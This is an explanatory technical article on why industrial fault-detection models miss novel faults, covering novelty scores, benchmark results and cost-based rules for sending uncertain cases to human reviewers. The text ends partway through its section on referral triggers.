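# Human roles in diagnosing out-of-distribution failures in industrial machine learning

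## What a learned model in a factory can and cannot recognise

Industrial machine learning is the use of statistical models fitted to recorded data to monitor products, machines and chemical processes. A factory trains such a model on past images or sensor readings and then runs it on new ones. Engineers test its accuracy beforehand, but only on inputs that resemble the training data. An input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution (OOD), and the tested accuracy does not apply to it. Sometimes the cause is a novel fault, a type of fault absent from the training data. Often it is something less serious, such as a new product or a broken thermometer, and a person has to work out which.

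### Three uses

In visual inspection, a camera photographs the product and the model sorts the images by defect. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (Sergin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses images from a hot steel rolling process with 14 known types of defect. Some types, such as cracks and chip marks, are easy to tell apart, but the black, white and "lite" versions of "overfill" have much the same shape and differ only in shade.

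Process monitoring suits plants where material flows through pipes and vessels and there is no single item to photograph. *Experimental time series data with and without anomalies*, by Muraleedharan, Ferre and colleagues, describes a small distillation plant, which separates liquids by boiling them. Its 38 sensors report temperatures, pressures, levels and flows, typically every 30 seconds. A monitoring model here is meant to detect readings that are no longer consistent with each other, such as an outflow close to zero while the feed continues.

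Predictive maintenance means estimating a machine's condition so that technicians can repair it before it breaks. The standard test case is a bearing in an electric motor. In *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Fault Diagnosis of a Rotating Machinery*, Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues (2024) cut recordings from a test rig at Case Western Reserve University into segments about 0.04 seconds long, each containing 512 readings. Their models assign each segment to one of six conditions: healthy, a fault on the inner ring, a fault on a ball, or a fault at one of three places on the outer ring.

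### Models that learn "normal" and models that sort faults

Engineers can train a model for any of these uses in two ways, and the choice decides what happens when a novel fault arrives.

One way is to train a model only on fault-free operation. The model then measures how far each new input departs from normal and raises an alarm above some threshold. Principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method much older than deep learning, is a common choice. It finds the few patterns in which normal readings rise and fall together, so readings that break those patterns stand out. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), a simulated chemical plant supervised by language models, uses PCA for this step. Such a model can detect a fault nobody has recorded if the fault changes the readings, but it does not identify the fault, and it raises the same alarm for a harmless change.

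The other way is to train a classifier on labelled examples, where a label is the recorded answer (normal, or a named fault). A typical classifier computes a raw score for each known class and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p(class) = exp(score of that class) / sum of exp(score) over all known classes

The probabilities always add up to one across the known classes, which leaves no probability for "none of these". Raw scores of 6, 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 98 per cent. Scores of −1, −5 and −6 give it the same 98 per cent, even though every class now scores poorly, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. A high percentage therefore means that one class beat the other known classes, but the classification may still be wrong.

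As Jalayer and colleagues point out, a classifier given a novel fault either names the wrong fault or labels the machine healthy. The second error is probably worse, because a wrong fault name at least brings a technician to the machine. Calibration, which is meant to make a model's stated confidence match how often it is right, doesn't remove the problem. Fathi, Kleinert and van de Venn report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning Operations for Predictive Maintenance Solutions* that even calibrated models misstate their certainty on OOD inputs. Engineers can add a novelty score, which measures how unlike the training data an input is.

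Many plants run both kinds in sequence, a detector followed by a classifier. Even then, the result is not a diagnosis, because it does not identify the physical cause of the abnormality. Li and Groth (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Diagnostic Reasoning for AI-Based Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Systems*, stress that a correct fault label is not necessarily enough to act on, since the labelled condition may be a symptom of something further upstream.

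### Four things that look alike in the data

Suppose a reactor's temperature reading rises three degrees above anything in the training data, and the model raises an alarm. At least four things could have happened.

| What it is | What happened at the reactor | Sensible response | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel fault | Debris partly blocks the cooling-water line, for the first time | Find and clear the blockage; go to a safe state, such as a controlled stop, if the danger grows | Cooling-water flow, the pipe itself |
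| New operating condition | The plant has switched to a product that runs hotter | Keep running; add the new condition to the training data | Production schedule |
| Drift | Deposits have slowly insulated the cooling surface | Plan a cleaning; check whether the model still fits | Trend over months, maintenance history |
| Failed sensor | The thermometer reads high and the reactor is no hotter | Replace the thermometer; leave the reactor alone | A second thermometer |

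An operating condition is any legitimate way of running the plant, set by product, load, material or season. Drift is gradual change in the data or in what they mean, caused by wear, recalibration or process changes. These categories can overlap, since deposits left long enough become a fault, and a thermometer can drift as well as fail. The distinction matters because each calls for a different response, and the wrong one can do harm. If operators mistake the blocked cooling line for a bad thermometer, the reactor goes on heating. They can also make the opposite mistake and cool a reactor that was fine because they believed the bad thermometer. The automatic temperature control may do this before anyone looks, returning the reading to its target while the reactor itself runs cold.

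Could a better model tell the four apart? In part, no, and the reason is mathematical. Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, writes a sensor reading as

y = x + b + n

where x is the true temperature, b the sensor's bias and n random noise. If the true temperature jumps by three degrees, y rises by three. If the bias jumps by three degrees, y rises by three in exactly the same way, noise included. The two cases produce the same distribution of readings, so no test on that one sensor can separate them better than chance. The same holds for a slow upward creep, as long as the process could plausibly creep at that speed.

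More information can help distinguish a sensor fault from a process change. One useful fact is the physical limit on how fast the process can change. In Klymenko's simulated heated vessel, the temperature can change by at most 0.02 °C per second, so a jump of one degree within ten seconds has to come from the instrument, while a rise of one degree over five minutes could be either. A second signal can also help. With one sensor, the method attributed only 2 of the 207 sensor drifts it detected to the instrument and classified 176 as process changes. With a second channel that measured the rate of change directly, it got 198 of 213 right. That channel had little noise and no faults of its own, so the method would probably be less accurate in a real plant. Data corruption between the sensor and the software, which calls for a repair to the data connection, was much easier to recognise in these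 simulations because it leaves oddities such as repeated segments, zeros and gaps.

A second thermometer can show whether the reactor is really hotter, but it can't distinguish the blocked pipe from the new product, since both heat the reactor. The shape of the signal isn't enough to distinguish them either. In the distillation plant that Muraleedharan and colleagues describe, a manual valve sets the feed without automatic flow control, so the outflow at the bottom normally drifts gradually. In a plant with tighter control, the same curve might be the first sign of a clog. Whether a change is legitimate depends partly on what people intended, which people can usually find in the production schedule but not in the sensor readings.

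New operating conditions are also common. *Multi-Condition Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems* (2024), a survey, traces them to changing demand, process adjustments and environmental disturbances. Operators will soon ignore an alarm system that treats each new condition as a fault.

### Why factories have few examples of faults

Factories mostly can't solve this by training on more faults. Serious faults are rare, so years of readings may contain only a handful of them or none. Maintenance makes them rarer still. For example, a plant that replaces its bearings on schedule never records how a bearing behaves in the week before it fails. Fathi and colleagues note that even abundant data from a machine normally leave out some of the ways it can fail.

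Plants also change while a model is in use. Fathi and colleagues list new recipes, new raw-material vendors, altered pass and fail criteria and ordinary wear among the causes. Even one machine can have several distinct working conditions. The researchers studied two milling machines of the same design that make artificial bone joints of different sizes, and reported accuracy gains of up to 25.2 per cent from training a separate model for each condition. Splitting the data this way leaves fewer examples for each model, and a fault recorded three years ago may come from a condition the plant no longer operates under.

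Someone also has to label the data. According to *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset* (2026), suitably labelled data from real chemical processes will remain scarce, partly because producing them takes a lot of effort. Companies also tend not to share their data, which slows outside research more than it slows the companies.

Some researchers have responded by causing faults on purpose. In *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods*, Arweiler, Jungjohann and colleagues (2025) built a laboratory plant around a two-litre vessel and ran 119 experiments, pairing most of the faulty runs with a fault-free one. Muraleedharan and colleagues partly closed valves to imitate clogged pipes and loosened the tubing of level gauges to imitate faulty instruments. Their labels include a separate code for the period when a fault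 exists but is not yet visible in the data. No model can detect the fault from those sensors during that period, however much data it was trained on.

Induced faults have limits as training material. They start at a known moment from a known cause, they include only faults that somebody thought of, and nobody will stage a dangerous one in a full-size plant.

### What people know that the model does not

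When something goes wrong, plant operators have to interpret the alarms, identify the likely cause, weigh the possible interventions and act before the plant reaches a protective shutdown, as Vyas and Mercangöz describe the job. On their rounds, operators also hear a pump grinding or smell a leak, which ordinary process sensors don't record. To capture some of this, Arweiler and colleagues added three webcams and a microphone to their plant, placing the microphone under the heated vessel or between two pumps. Few plants have such recordings to train on, and Arweiler and colleagues observe that human operators still play a major role in noticing and handling anomalies.

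Maintenance technicians know what happened to the equipment. A strange level reading means something different the day after someone replaced the gauge than it does when nobody has touched the gauge for a year. Technicians can also inspect the equipment and easily see faults that are hard to identify from the data, such as a loosened tube on a level gauge.

The process engineer understands what the plant is meant to do and what it physically can do. The engineer usually hears about a new supplier's raw material, a trial at higher load or a changed recipe before it shows up in any reading. A process engineer can also supply numbers such as the limit on how fast a temperature can change, which was important in the heated-vessel example.

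Data scientists build and maintain the model. They often know the plant least well of the four, but they know what went into the training data. Muraleedharan and colleagues, for example, cut the start-up and shutdown phases out of their published dataset. A model trained on it has no examples of start-ups, so an alarm during one gives very little information about the plant. An operator cannot tell from the screen that start-ups were left out of the training data.

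All the evidence needed to diagnose the reactor alarm may exist but be spread across four people, one of whom has left for the day. The evidence is useful only if they can still do this kind of reasoning, a skill that may fade when automation handles the routine cases.

### The Tennessee Eastman Process

Much of the research on these problems uses the same simulated chemical plant, known as the Tennessee Eastman Process after the Eastman Chemical Company. Downs and Vogel (1993) published the simulation, which has 12 adjustable valves and 41 measurements, in *A plant-wide industrial process control problem*. It gave researchers an alternative to real process data, which were not openly available. The plant consists of a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a recycle compressor and a stripper (a column that removes dissolved components from the product). It turns four gases into two liquid products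 through reactions that give off heat.

The usual datasets record 52 variables and contain 20 or 21 faults, depending on the version. *SensorSCAN* (2022) describes faults 1 to 7 as sudden steps in a process variable, 8 to 12 as random variation, 13 as a slow drift in reaction speed, and 14 and 15 as sticking valves. Five more are classed as unknown. Fault 4, a step in the reactor's cooling water temperature, and fault 13 both disturb the reactor's heat balance, so the simulation includes a version of the reactor puzzle. In the test runs in *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025), each fault begins after eight simulated hours, so researchers can measure how long a method takes to respond.

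The control system compensates for some disturbances so well that the process hardly changes, while others need an operator, according to *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019). Faults 3, 9 and 15 cause no observable change in the statistics of the data. Studies commonly leave these three out, as *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) does, so a reader comparing accuracy figures should check which faults they cover.

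A larger version, the *Extended Tennessee Eastman Reference Data*, has 28 faults and six operating modes, with 500 simulated runs of each fault and further runs in which the plant moves between modes. The modes matter for OOD work because they change what a known fault looks like. In *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, Li, Atoui and Li (2025) plotted fault 2 in modes 1 and 4 and found two separate clusters. A boundary loose enough to contain both clusters also contains the space between them, where a novel fault can be mistaken for fault 2.

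The Tennessee Eastman simulation is simpler and cleaner than a real plant, so results on it are likely to overstate how well a method would work in practice. Arweiler and colleagues report excellent results on the simulated data but very poor ones in preliminary tests of the same methods on their laboratory plant. In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) tested 30 detection methods on data from a real pilot plant. Average scores were far below those reported for the simulation, and simple techniques such as PCA often matched or outperformed the deep-learning models.

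## Detecting that a case lies outside the training data

Before a person can examine an unfamiliar case, the plant needs a way to detect it. The confidence that a classifier reports is a poor warning, so engineers compute a separate novelty score and flag the input when the score passes a threshold. Several such scores exist, and each misses some faults.

### Why a classifier's confidence is no warning

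Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, so raw scores of 6, 1 and 0 for three known bearing faults give the first a probability of 99 per cent, even if the true fault is none of the three. A more violent novel fault can raise that probability further. The last layer of a typical network multiplies the features it receives by fixed weights, so doubling those features roughly doubles the raw scores. Scores of 12, 2 and 0 give the top class 99.995 per cent. Confidence can therefore rise as an input moves away from the training data.

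Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier's uncertainty reflects doubt about which known label fits best, not about whether any of them fits. They tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images. On average, more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images were accepted too. The test used everyday photographs, so the rate may differ in a factory, but the same limitation applies to classifiers there.

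Low confidence isn't good evidence of novelty either. The classifiers were uncertain about photographs that showed several known objects at once, although these came from the same collection as the training images. Novelty detection is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the AUROC for telling the crowded photographs from unfamiliar ones was only about 0.6. A steel defect with a shade between "white" and "lite" could confuse an inspection model in the same way.

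A common repair is to divide the raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax. Sergin and colleagues use a temperature of 1,000, at which scores of 6, 1 and 0 give the top class 33.5 per cent, barely more than an even split. This figure isn't meaningful as a probability, but engineers can compare it between inputs. It still depends only on differences between raw scores, so it can't identify an input that scores poorly on every class.

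A model's confidence may be more useful when engineers track it over time. Fathi and colleagues added a second classifier that flags unusual sequences in a maintenance model's confidence values. The classifier reached a mean accuracy of 94.35 per cent on a demonstrator built by a maker of pneumatic components. That figure doesn't separate missed faults from false alarms, so it is hard to tell how useful the method would be to a maintenance crew.

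### Two scores from principal component analysis

For a model that learns only normal operation, every fault is novel. Principal component analysis (PCA) gives such a model two novelty scores, and engineers can calculate both in four steps:

1. Standardise each sensor, so that its normal readings have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Find the patterns, called components, in which the normal readings vary together, and keep the few with the largest variance.
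3. For a new reading x, calculate its strength t on each kept component.
4. Rebuild the reading from the kept components alone. Call the result x̂.

The scores are then

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … (over the kept components)

SPE = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … (over the sensors)

where λ is the variance of a component in normal data. T-squared is large when a familiar pattern appears at an unfamiliar strength. The squared prediction error (SPE), which many papers call Q, is large when the readings break the pattern.

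If two thermometers on the same reactor have standardised readings with a correlation of 0.9, the first principal component is (x₁ + x₂)/√2, which captures the readings moving together and has a variance of 1.9. Keeping only that component leaves out the difference between the readings, (x₁ − x₂)/√2, which has a variance of 0.1.

| Reading | Strength on the kept component | Rebuilt reading | T² | SPE |
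|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | (2, 2) | 8 / 1.9 = 4.2 | 0 |
| (1.5, −1.5) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5 |

In normal operation the SPE averages 0.1, so a value of 4.5 is 45 times the average. Yet neither thermometer's reading is extreme on its own. If the readings follow a bell curve, each is at least 1.5 standard deviations from its average about 13 per cent of the time. The combination is abnormal because the two thermometers normally rise and fall together but now disagree, which a separate alarm limit on each would miss. The reading (2, 2) is much less unusual, since about 4 per cent of normal readings have a higher T-squared.

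On the Tennessee Eastman simulation, PCA with 15 components detected on average 61.77 per cent of faulty samples by T-squared and 74.72 per cent by SPE, according to *Explainability* (2021). Those averages leave out faults 3, 9 and 15, which barely change the data. *Second-Order Component Analysis for Fault Detection* (2021) includes fault 15, a sticking valve in the condenser's cooling water. For this fault, PCA missed 94.25 per cent of the faulty samples while flagging 1.88 per cent of normal ones, and an autoencoder, a type of neural network, did no better.

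PCA also assumes that the relationships between sensors are linear. In *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025), ten copies of the Tennessee Eastman simulator ran side by side with a fault in only one. PCA detected none of the faults, and methods that allow curved relationships did better. But PCA often matched deep learning in the pilot-plant tests by Hartung and colleagues, so the more flexible method doesn't always perform better on a real plant.

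For faults that develop slowly, engineers can add up small excesses over time instead of judging each reading alone. A cumulative sum does this:

S(now) = max(0, S(before) + score − allowance)

The allowance is slightly above the score's normal average, so the sum stays near zero until the score has stayed high for a while. *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2020) describes combining this sum with PCA as a workable way to detect such faults, but only a relatively long time after they begin.

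### Scores from neural networks

An autoencoder compresses an input and then tries to rebuild it. Its novelty score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². This is the same formula as the SPE, but an autoencoder can also model curved relationships. Engineers train the network on normal data, so it should rebuild normal inputs well and faulty ones badly. The method can fail if the network is flexible enough to rebuild faulty inputs well too.

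Some methods for images rebuild features instead of pixels. Features are the numbers a network computes to describe each patch of an image. *Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) describes a method that summarises the test image in a handful of "prototypes", typical patterns of its normal parts, and uses them to rebuild the features of every patch. A scratch usually matches none of the prototypes, so the rebuilt features differ from the original ones there, and the method marks that spot.

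Distance in a classifier's feature space is another score. Engineers pass the training data through the network, stop at the layer before the class scores, and calculate the average feature vector μ of each class. A new input x with features g(x) then has, for each class k, the squared Mahalanobis distance

D_k(x) = (g(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (g(x) − μ_k)

and the novelty score is the smallest D_k over all known classes. The matrix Σ holds the variances and correlations of the features, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where normal data hardly vary. The two thermometers show why this matters. In plain squared distance, (2, 2) is 8 from the average and (1.5, −1.5) only 4.5. In squared Mahalanobis distance the values are 4.2 and 45.

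Detectors that rely on a classifier's features can fail because the classifier was trained only to separate known classes from each other, not from unknown ones. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect images of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, close to chance, because the dogs' features overlapped with the cats'. In larger networks, they raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful features. However, they needed the unfamiliar images to choose those features, and features that worked for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

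Some methods add a relative test. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) rejects a bearing recording as unknown if it lies more than three standard deviations from its nearest class, or if that distance is more than 0.3 times the distance to the second nearest class. The relative test suits the experiment's novel fault, a bearing damaged on both rings when the training data contain only damage to one or the other. A recording of this fault may lie between two known classes without being very far from either.

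Engineers can also train several networks separately and measure how far they disagree. Jalayer and colleagues average the networks' probabilities for each class, written p̄, and calculate the entropy

H = −Σ p̄ ln p̄ (over the known classes)

Suppose two networks assign a probability of 99 per cent to an inner-ring fault, and two others assign 99 per cent to a ball fault. The average is an even split, and its entropy, H, is 0.693. If all four had assigned 99 per cent to the inner-ring fault, H would be 0.056.

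H also reaches 0.693 when all four networks assign probability 0.5 to each of the same two known faults, so a high H does not always mean that the networks disagree. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks from H leaves only the part due to disagreement. The result is 0.693 − 0.056 = 0.637 for the four confident networks that disagree, and 0 for the four that agree.

Networks trained on the same recordings can also agree on the wrong answer. Li, Lu and colleagues add that this kind of uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate. In their test, more training data made a related method worse at detecting unfamiliar images. An ensemble might therefore give less warning than expected at a plant that has collected years of data on a few known faults.

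### Extreme-value thresholds and open-set diagnosis

An ordinary classifier assigns every case to a known fault. In open-set fault diagnosis, the model can also reject a case as unknown, which requires a limit on how far a sample may lie from a class and still be assigned to it. A single limit for all classes works badly when the samples of one fault are tightly grouped and those of another are scattered.

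Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, gives each class its own limit. Li, Atoui and Li apply it as follows:

1. Take the training samples that the classifier labels correctly and divide each class into clusters, as many as there are operating modes.
2. Calculate each sample's Mahalanobis distance to the centre of its cluster.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest of these distances.
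4. For a new sample, let the classifier name a class, and find the distance d to the nearest cluster of that class.
5. Calculate q = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ) for d above τ, and reject the sample as unknown if q passes a threshold.

τ, λ and κ are the fitted position, width and shape of the curve (this λ is unrelated to the variances in PCA). If they are 4, 2 and 2, for example, q is 22 per cent for a sample at distance 5 and 98 per cent for a sample at distance 8.

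The value q only places the sample among the most extreme known samples. It is not the probability that the fault is novel, which also depends on how often novel faults occur. Nobody can estimate that frequency well from data that contain no novel faults.

Clustering addresses the problem that one fault can look different in each operating mode, but someone still has to choose the number of clusters.

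### Experiments with withheld faults

Researchers can imitate a novel fault by leaving a known one out of the training data and then testing on it.

Jalayer and colleagues withheld each of the six bearing conditions in the Case Western Reserve data in turn. They compared two ensembles of four networks, one with identical designs and one with mixed designs, with two single networks that give varied answers. One uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and the other is a Bayesian network, which draws its weights at random from a learned distribution.

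They also tried two thresholds on the entropy. The cautious one uses only known conditions and equals the third quartile of their entropy values plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. The tuned one is the value that best separates known from withheld examples in a validation set. The percentages are averages over the six withheld conditions.

| Method | Withheld detected, cautious threshold | Known wrongly flagged, cautious threshold | Withheld detected, tuned threshold | Known wrongly flagged, tuned threshold |
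|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed ensemble | 97.5 | 10.3 | 89.1 | 1.8 |
| Identical ensemble | 93.9 | 14.6 | 80.2 | 3.3 |
| Dropout | 71.4 | 9.0 | 67.4 | 7.0 |
| Bayesian network | 70.4 | 14.9 | 61.0 | 8.3 |

Ball faults were among the hardest to detect when they were withheld from training. With the cautious threshold, dropout detected 54.9 per cent of them and the Bayesian network 47 per cent, against 93.1 per cent for the mixed ensemble. The single-network methods did worse when healthy bearings were withheld instead, but a plant would nearly always have data from healthy bearings.

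There are two reasons to expect worse results in a factory. First, the researchers tuned the threshold using examples of the condition that is supposed to be unknown, and a plant facing a new fault would have no such examples. Second, they split the segments at random even though neighbouring segments share 312 of their 512 readings, so many test segments of known conditions overlap with training segments. This overlap probably makes known conditions look more familiar than they would in a fresh recording, and makes the false-flag rates too low.

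The same researchers added artificial noise to imitate a disturbed sensor. When the noise had about three times the power of the signal, the ensembles detected between 80 and 100 per cent of the noisy segments in most tests. When noise and signal were equally strong, the ensembles detected over 60 per cent, while the other two methods detected less than 50 per cent. Detection rates fell sharply when the noise was slight.

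Li, Atoui and Li used the Tennessee Eastman simulation of a chemical plant. Their training data covered normal operation and 12 faults, and they withheld three other faults, one at a time: fault 6 (the loss of a feed), fault 12 (random variation in the temperature of the condenser's cooling water) and fault 20 (cause unknown). They repeated this for six pairs of operating modes, for 18 tests in total.

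The paper's proposed method accepted 1.28 per cent of novel-fault samples as a known condition and wrongly rejected 1.12 per cent of known samples. Six existing methods, including the plain softmax probability, rejected only 1 to 2 per cent of known samples but accepted more than half of the novel ones. The paper abbreviates the share of accepted novel faults as FAR, for "false acceptance rate". Most work on process monitoring uses FAR for "false alarm rate", which is nearly the opposite error, so the two are easy to confuse when comparing papers.

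Fault 20 was the hardest for softmax, whose accuracy averaged about 94 per cent with fault 6 withheld, 83 per cent with fault 12 and 72 per cent with fault 20. These figures count known and novel samples together, so a withheld fault that contributes few samples can look easier than it is. In one pair of modes, five of the six existing methods scored between 56.4 and 56.9 per cent on fault 20, which suggests that all five accepted nearly every sample of the novel fault as known.

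The next test used a small physical rig with two heating and cooling loops, where the novel fault was a blocked pump or a blocked pipe. Softmax scored 17 per cent with the blocked pump as the novel fault and 29 per cent with the blocked pipe. ViM, an existing method that combines features with raw scores, had averaged 74 per cent on the simulation but scored above 99 per cent on the rig, almost the same as the new method. Because results can differ this much between systems, engineers can't safely choose a method for their plant by its rank on someone else's data.

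The test samples also came from the same operating modes as the training data, so the experiment shows that the new method can distinguish a novel fault from known conditions, but not whether it can distinguish one from a new operating condition. The method would probably reject both.

Sergin and colleagues took 3,732 images of hot-rolled steel and withheld four of the defect types from training, one at a time. Using the softmax probability to detect the withheld type gave an AUROC above 0.9 for black overfill, around 0.8 for two other types and about 0.7 for a fourth. Black overfill was easy to detect because the related defects left in the training data are pale. The fourth type has only 18 images, so its result is uncertain. Combining temperature scaling with a small deliberate change to each image improved on plain softmax for the other three types but not for this one.

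Using the family tree of defects improved the results further. During training, the loss function penalizes confusing two kinds of overfill less than confusing overfill with a crack. For a known defect, the network should then assign the second-highest probability to a closely related type, and the novelty score rises when that probability goes to a type from an unrelated family. The median AUROC rose for all four withheld types. This is one of the easier ways to use inspectors' knowledge, since many plants already sort their defects into families.

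*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder inspection benchmark because methods scored within a percentage point of each other on the older ones. Its more than 8,000 images show eight kinds of product, including transparent and overlapping objects, and some defects are extremely small. Methods learn only from defect-free images, so every defect lies outside their training data. The main measure, AU-PRO, is high when a method marks most of each defect and wrongly marks few normal pixels. The best methods averaged below 60 per cent.

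Liang and Osorio Rivera retrained the prototype method on this benchmark with its default settings. Its AUROC for telling defective images from good ones was 63.4 per cent, compared with 99.7 per cent on the older MVTec AD benchmark and 50 per cent for random guessing.

Lighting accounts for only part of the difficulty. According to MVTec, the company that publishes the data, one hidden test set shows products under regular lighting and another shows the same scenes under varied lighting. The prototype method's AU-PRO was already low under regular lighting, at 34.5 per cent, and fell to 28.5 per cent under varied lighting. Other methods are far more sensitive to lighting. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that MSFlow lost 51.1 per cent of its AU-PRO between the two sets. *SuperADD* (2026) describes a 2026 competition on the same data, where the theme was still robustness to lighting.

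Changing the background can also make detection worse. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the plain backgrounds of the older benchmark with random textures but kept the same products and defects. The performance of popular methods fell by 1.7 to 16 percentage points, and in some cases their ranking changed.

### What novelty scores miss

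A novelty score is calculated from the recorded data, so a fault that leaves those data unchanged also leaves the score unchanged, whatever the formula. A pump leaking oil onto the floor may have normal pressure and flow for days. The sticking valve in the Tennessee Eastman simulation is nearly as hard to detect, because the control system hides most of its effect.

A novel fault can also resemble a known one. Li, Lu and colleagues measured how much of this problem is unavoidable by training a simple classifier directly on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with features from a very large network pre-trained on internet images, the classifier's AUROC fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect on a hard test. Bigger networks narrowed the gap only slowly. A factory that uses such a network should expect it to mistake some novel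 defects for familiar ones.

Thresholds are also hard to set. One option is to use only known data, as Sergin and colleagues do by taking a high percentile of the scores on validation images. This controls how often the model flags familiar inputs, and so how many alerts people receive, but the share of novel faults it will detect remains unknown. The alert rate stays controlled only while new data resemble the validation data. Drift can push ordinary readings over the threshold, and a model that adapts to new data may learn to treat a slowly developing fault as normal.

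Engineers can also tune the model on known anomalies, which works if the next fault resembles them. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on images of keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "unfamiliar" class of cups and skyscrapers. It classified bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice, which are more similar to porcupines. Training on staged faults in a factory could give engineers the same false reassurance, because the model may still miss faults unlike the staged ones. In a separate test, training a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar images cut its accuracy on distorted versions of familiar ones by more than 10 per cent. An inspection model trained this way might detect more new defects but get worse at recognising known ones when an ageing lamp changes the lighting.

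Settings other than the threshold can have the same problem. The prototype method uses six prototypes by default, which worked well on the older benchmarks. On the new one, Liang and Osorio Rivera found that a single prototype worked better for marking defects, but they had no explanation for it.

A high novelty score doesn't show why an input is unusual. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. It lists several causes: a blurred camera or a loose sensor mounting, software that mixes up Celsius and Fahrenheit, heavier fog than the designers expected, and gaps in the training data. Any of these, or a rare but legitimate way of running the plant, can raise the score as much as a novel fault does.

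Engineers can break the score down by sensor to see which sensors account for the novelty. For the two thermometers reading 1.5 and −1.5, the SPE of 4.5 splits into 2.25 from each. The thermometers clearly disagree, but engineers cannot tell from the score which one is wrong, or whether both are right and one side of the reactor is hotter.

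## Choosing which cases go to a person

A referral passes a case from the model to a person for decision. People have time for only a small share of the cases a model processes, so someone has to choose which ones they see. Each referral takes working time and sometimes delays production, while leaving a case to the model risks a wrong decision. Weighing that risk against the time and delay gives a simple rule for familiar cases, but unfamiliar cases need a second rule.

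### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose the model's answer is right with probability p, a wrong answer costs L and a review costs c. If the model keeps the case, the expected cost is (1 − p) × L. If a perfect reviewer takes it, the cost is c. The plant should therefore refer the case when

(1 − p) × L > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c/L

Chow's rule sends a case to a person when the model's probability of error is greater than c/L, the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. It is named after C. K. Chow, who worked on the problem from the 1950s. If a review costs 50 and an error costs 5,000, c/L is 0.01, and a person should see every case in which the model's confidence is below 99 per cent.

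If reviewers also make mistakes, at a rate e, and their errors cost as much as the model's, the expected cost of a review is c + eL and the cut-off becomes 1 − c/L − e. With an error rate of 5 per cent, the expected cost of a review is 50 + 250 = 300, and the cut-off falls to 94 per cent. A case at 96 per cent should now stay with the model, where its expected cost is 200.

Errors usually differ in cost. Suppose a missed fault costs 5,000, a needless repair costs 500 and a perfect review still costs 50. If the probability of a fault is q, calling the machine healthy costs 5,000q on average and ordering a repair costs 500(1 − q). Both exceed 50 when q is between 1 and 90 per cent, so those cases should go to a person. The cost of a review can also vary, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule that allows for this. For example, if calling out an engineer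 at night costs 400, the cut-off for a perfect reviewer is 92 per cent until morning.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't need an exact probability, only which side of the cut-off a case falls on. But when the cut-off is 99 per cent, even a small overestimate can put a case on the wrong side. If a model reports 99.5 per cent on cases where it is right 97 per cent of the time, it keeps them all at an expected cost of 150 each, three times the cost of a review. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work that found Chow's rule performed poorly when the probabilities were far off, and that proposed a separate threshold for each class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes another option, which is to limit the share of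 cases that people receive and minimise cost within that limit.

The same score also means different things in different models. Rožanec, Montini and colleagues (2023) worked with inspection images from Philips and Iber-Oleff, a maker of car parts. In *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning*, they recommend calibrating every model so that a given score always means the same thing. Otherwise, a plant that replaces its model but keeps the old cut-off may unintentionally change how many cases people see.

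### Why unfamiliar cases need a separate trigger

Chow's rule fails for novel faults because it relies on the classifier's confidence. Suppose the true probabilities for a recording are 19.9 per cent for an inner-ring fault, 0.1 per cent for a ball fault and 80 per cent for a new fault. The classifier has no category for the new fault, so it divides all the probability between the two it knows and reports 99.5 per cent for the inner ring. Chow's rule therefore doesn't send the recording to a person, even though the classifier's answer has about an 80 per cent chance of being wrong.

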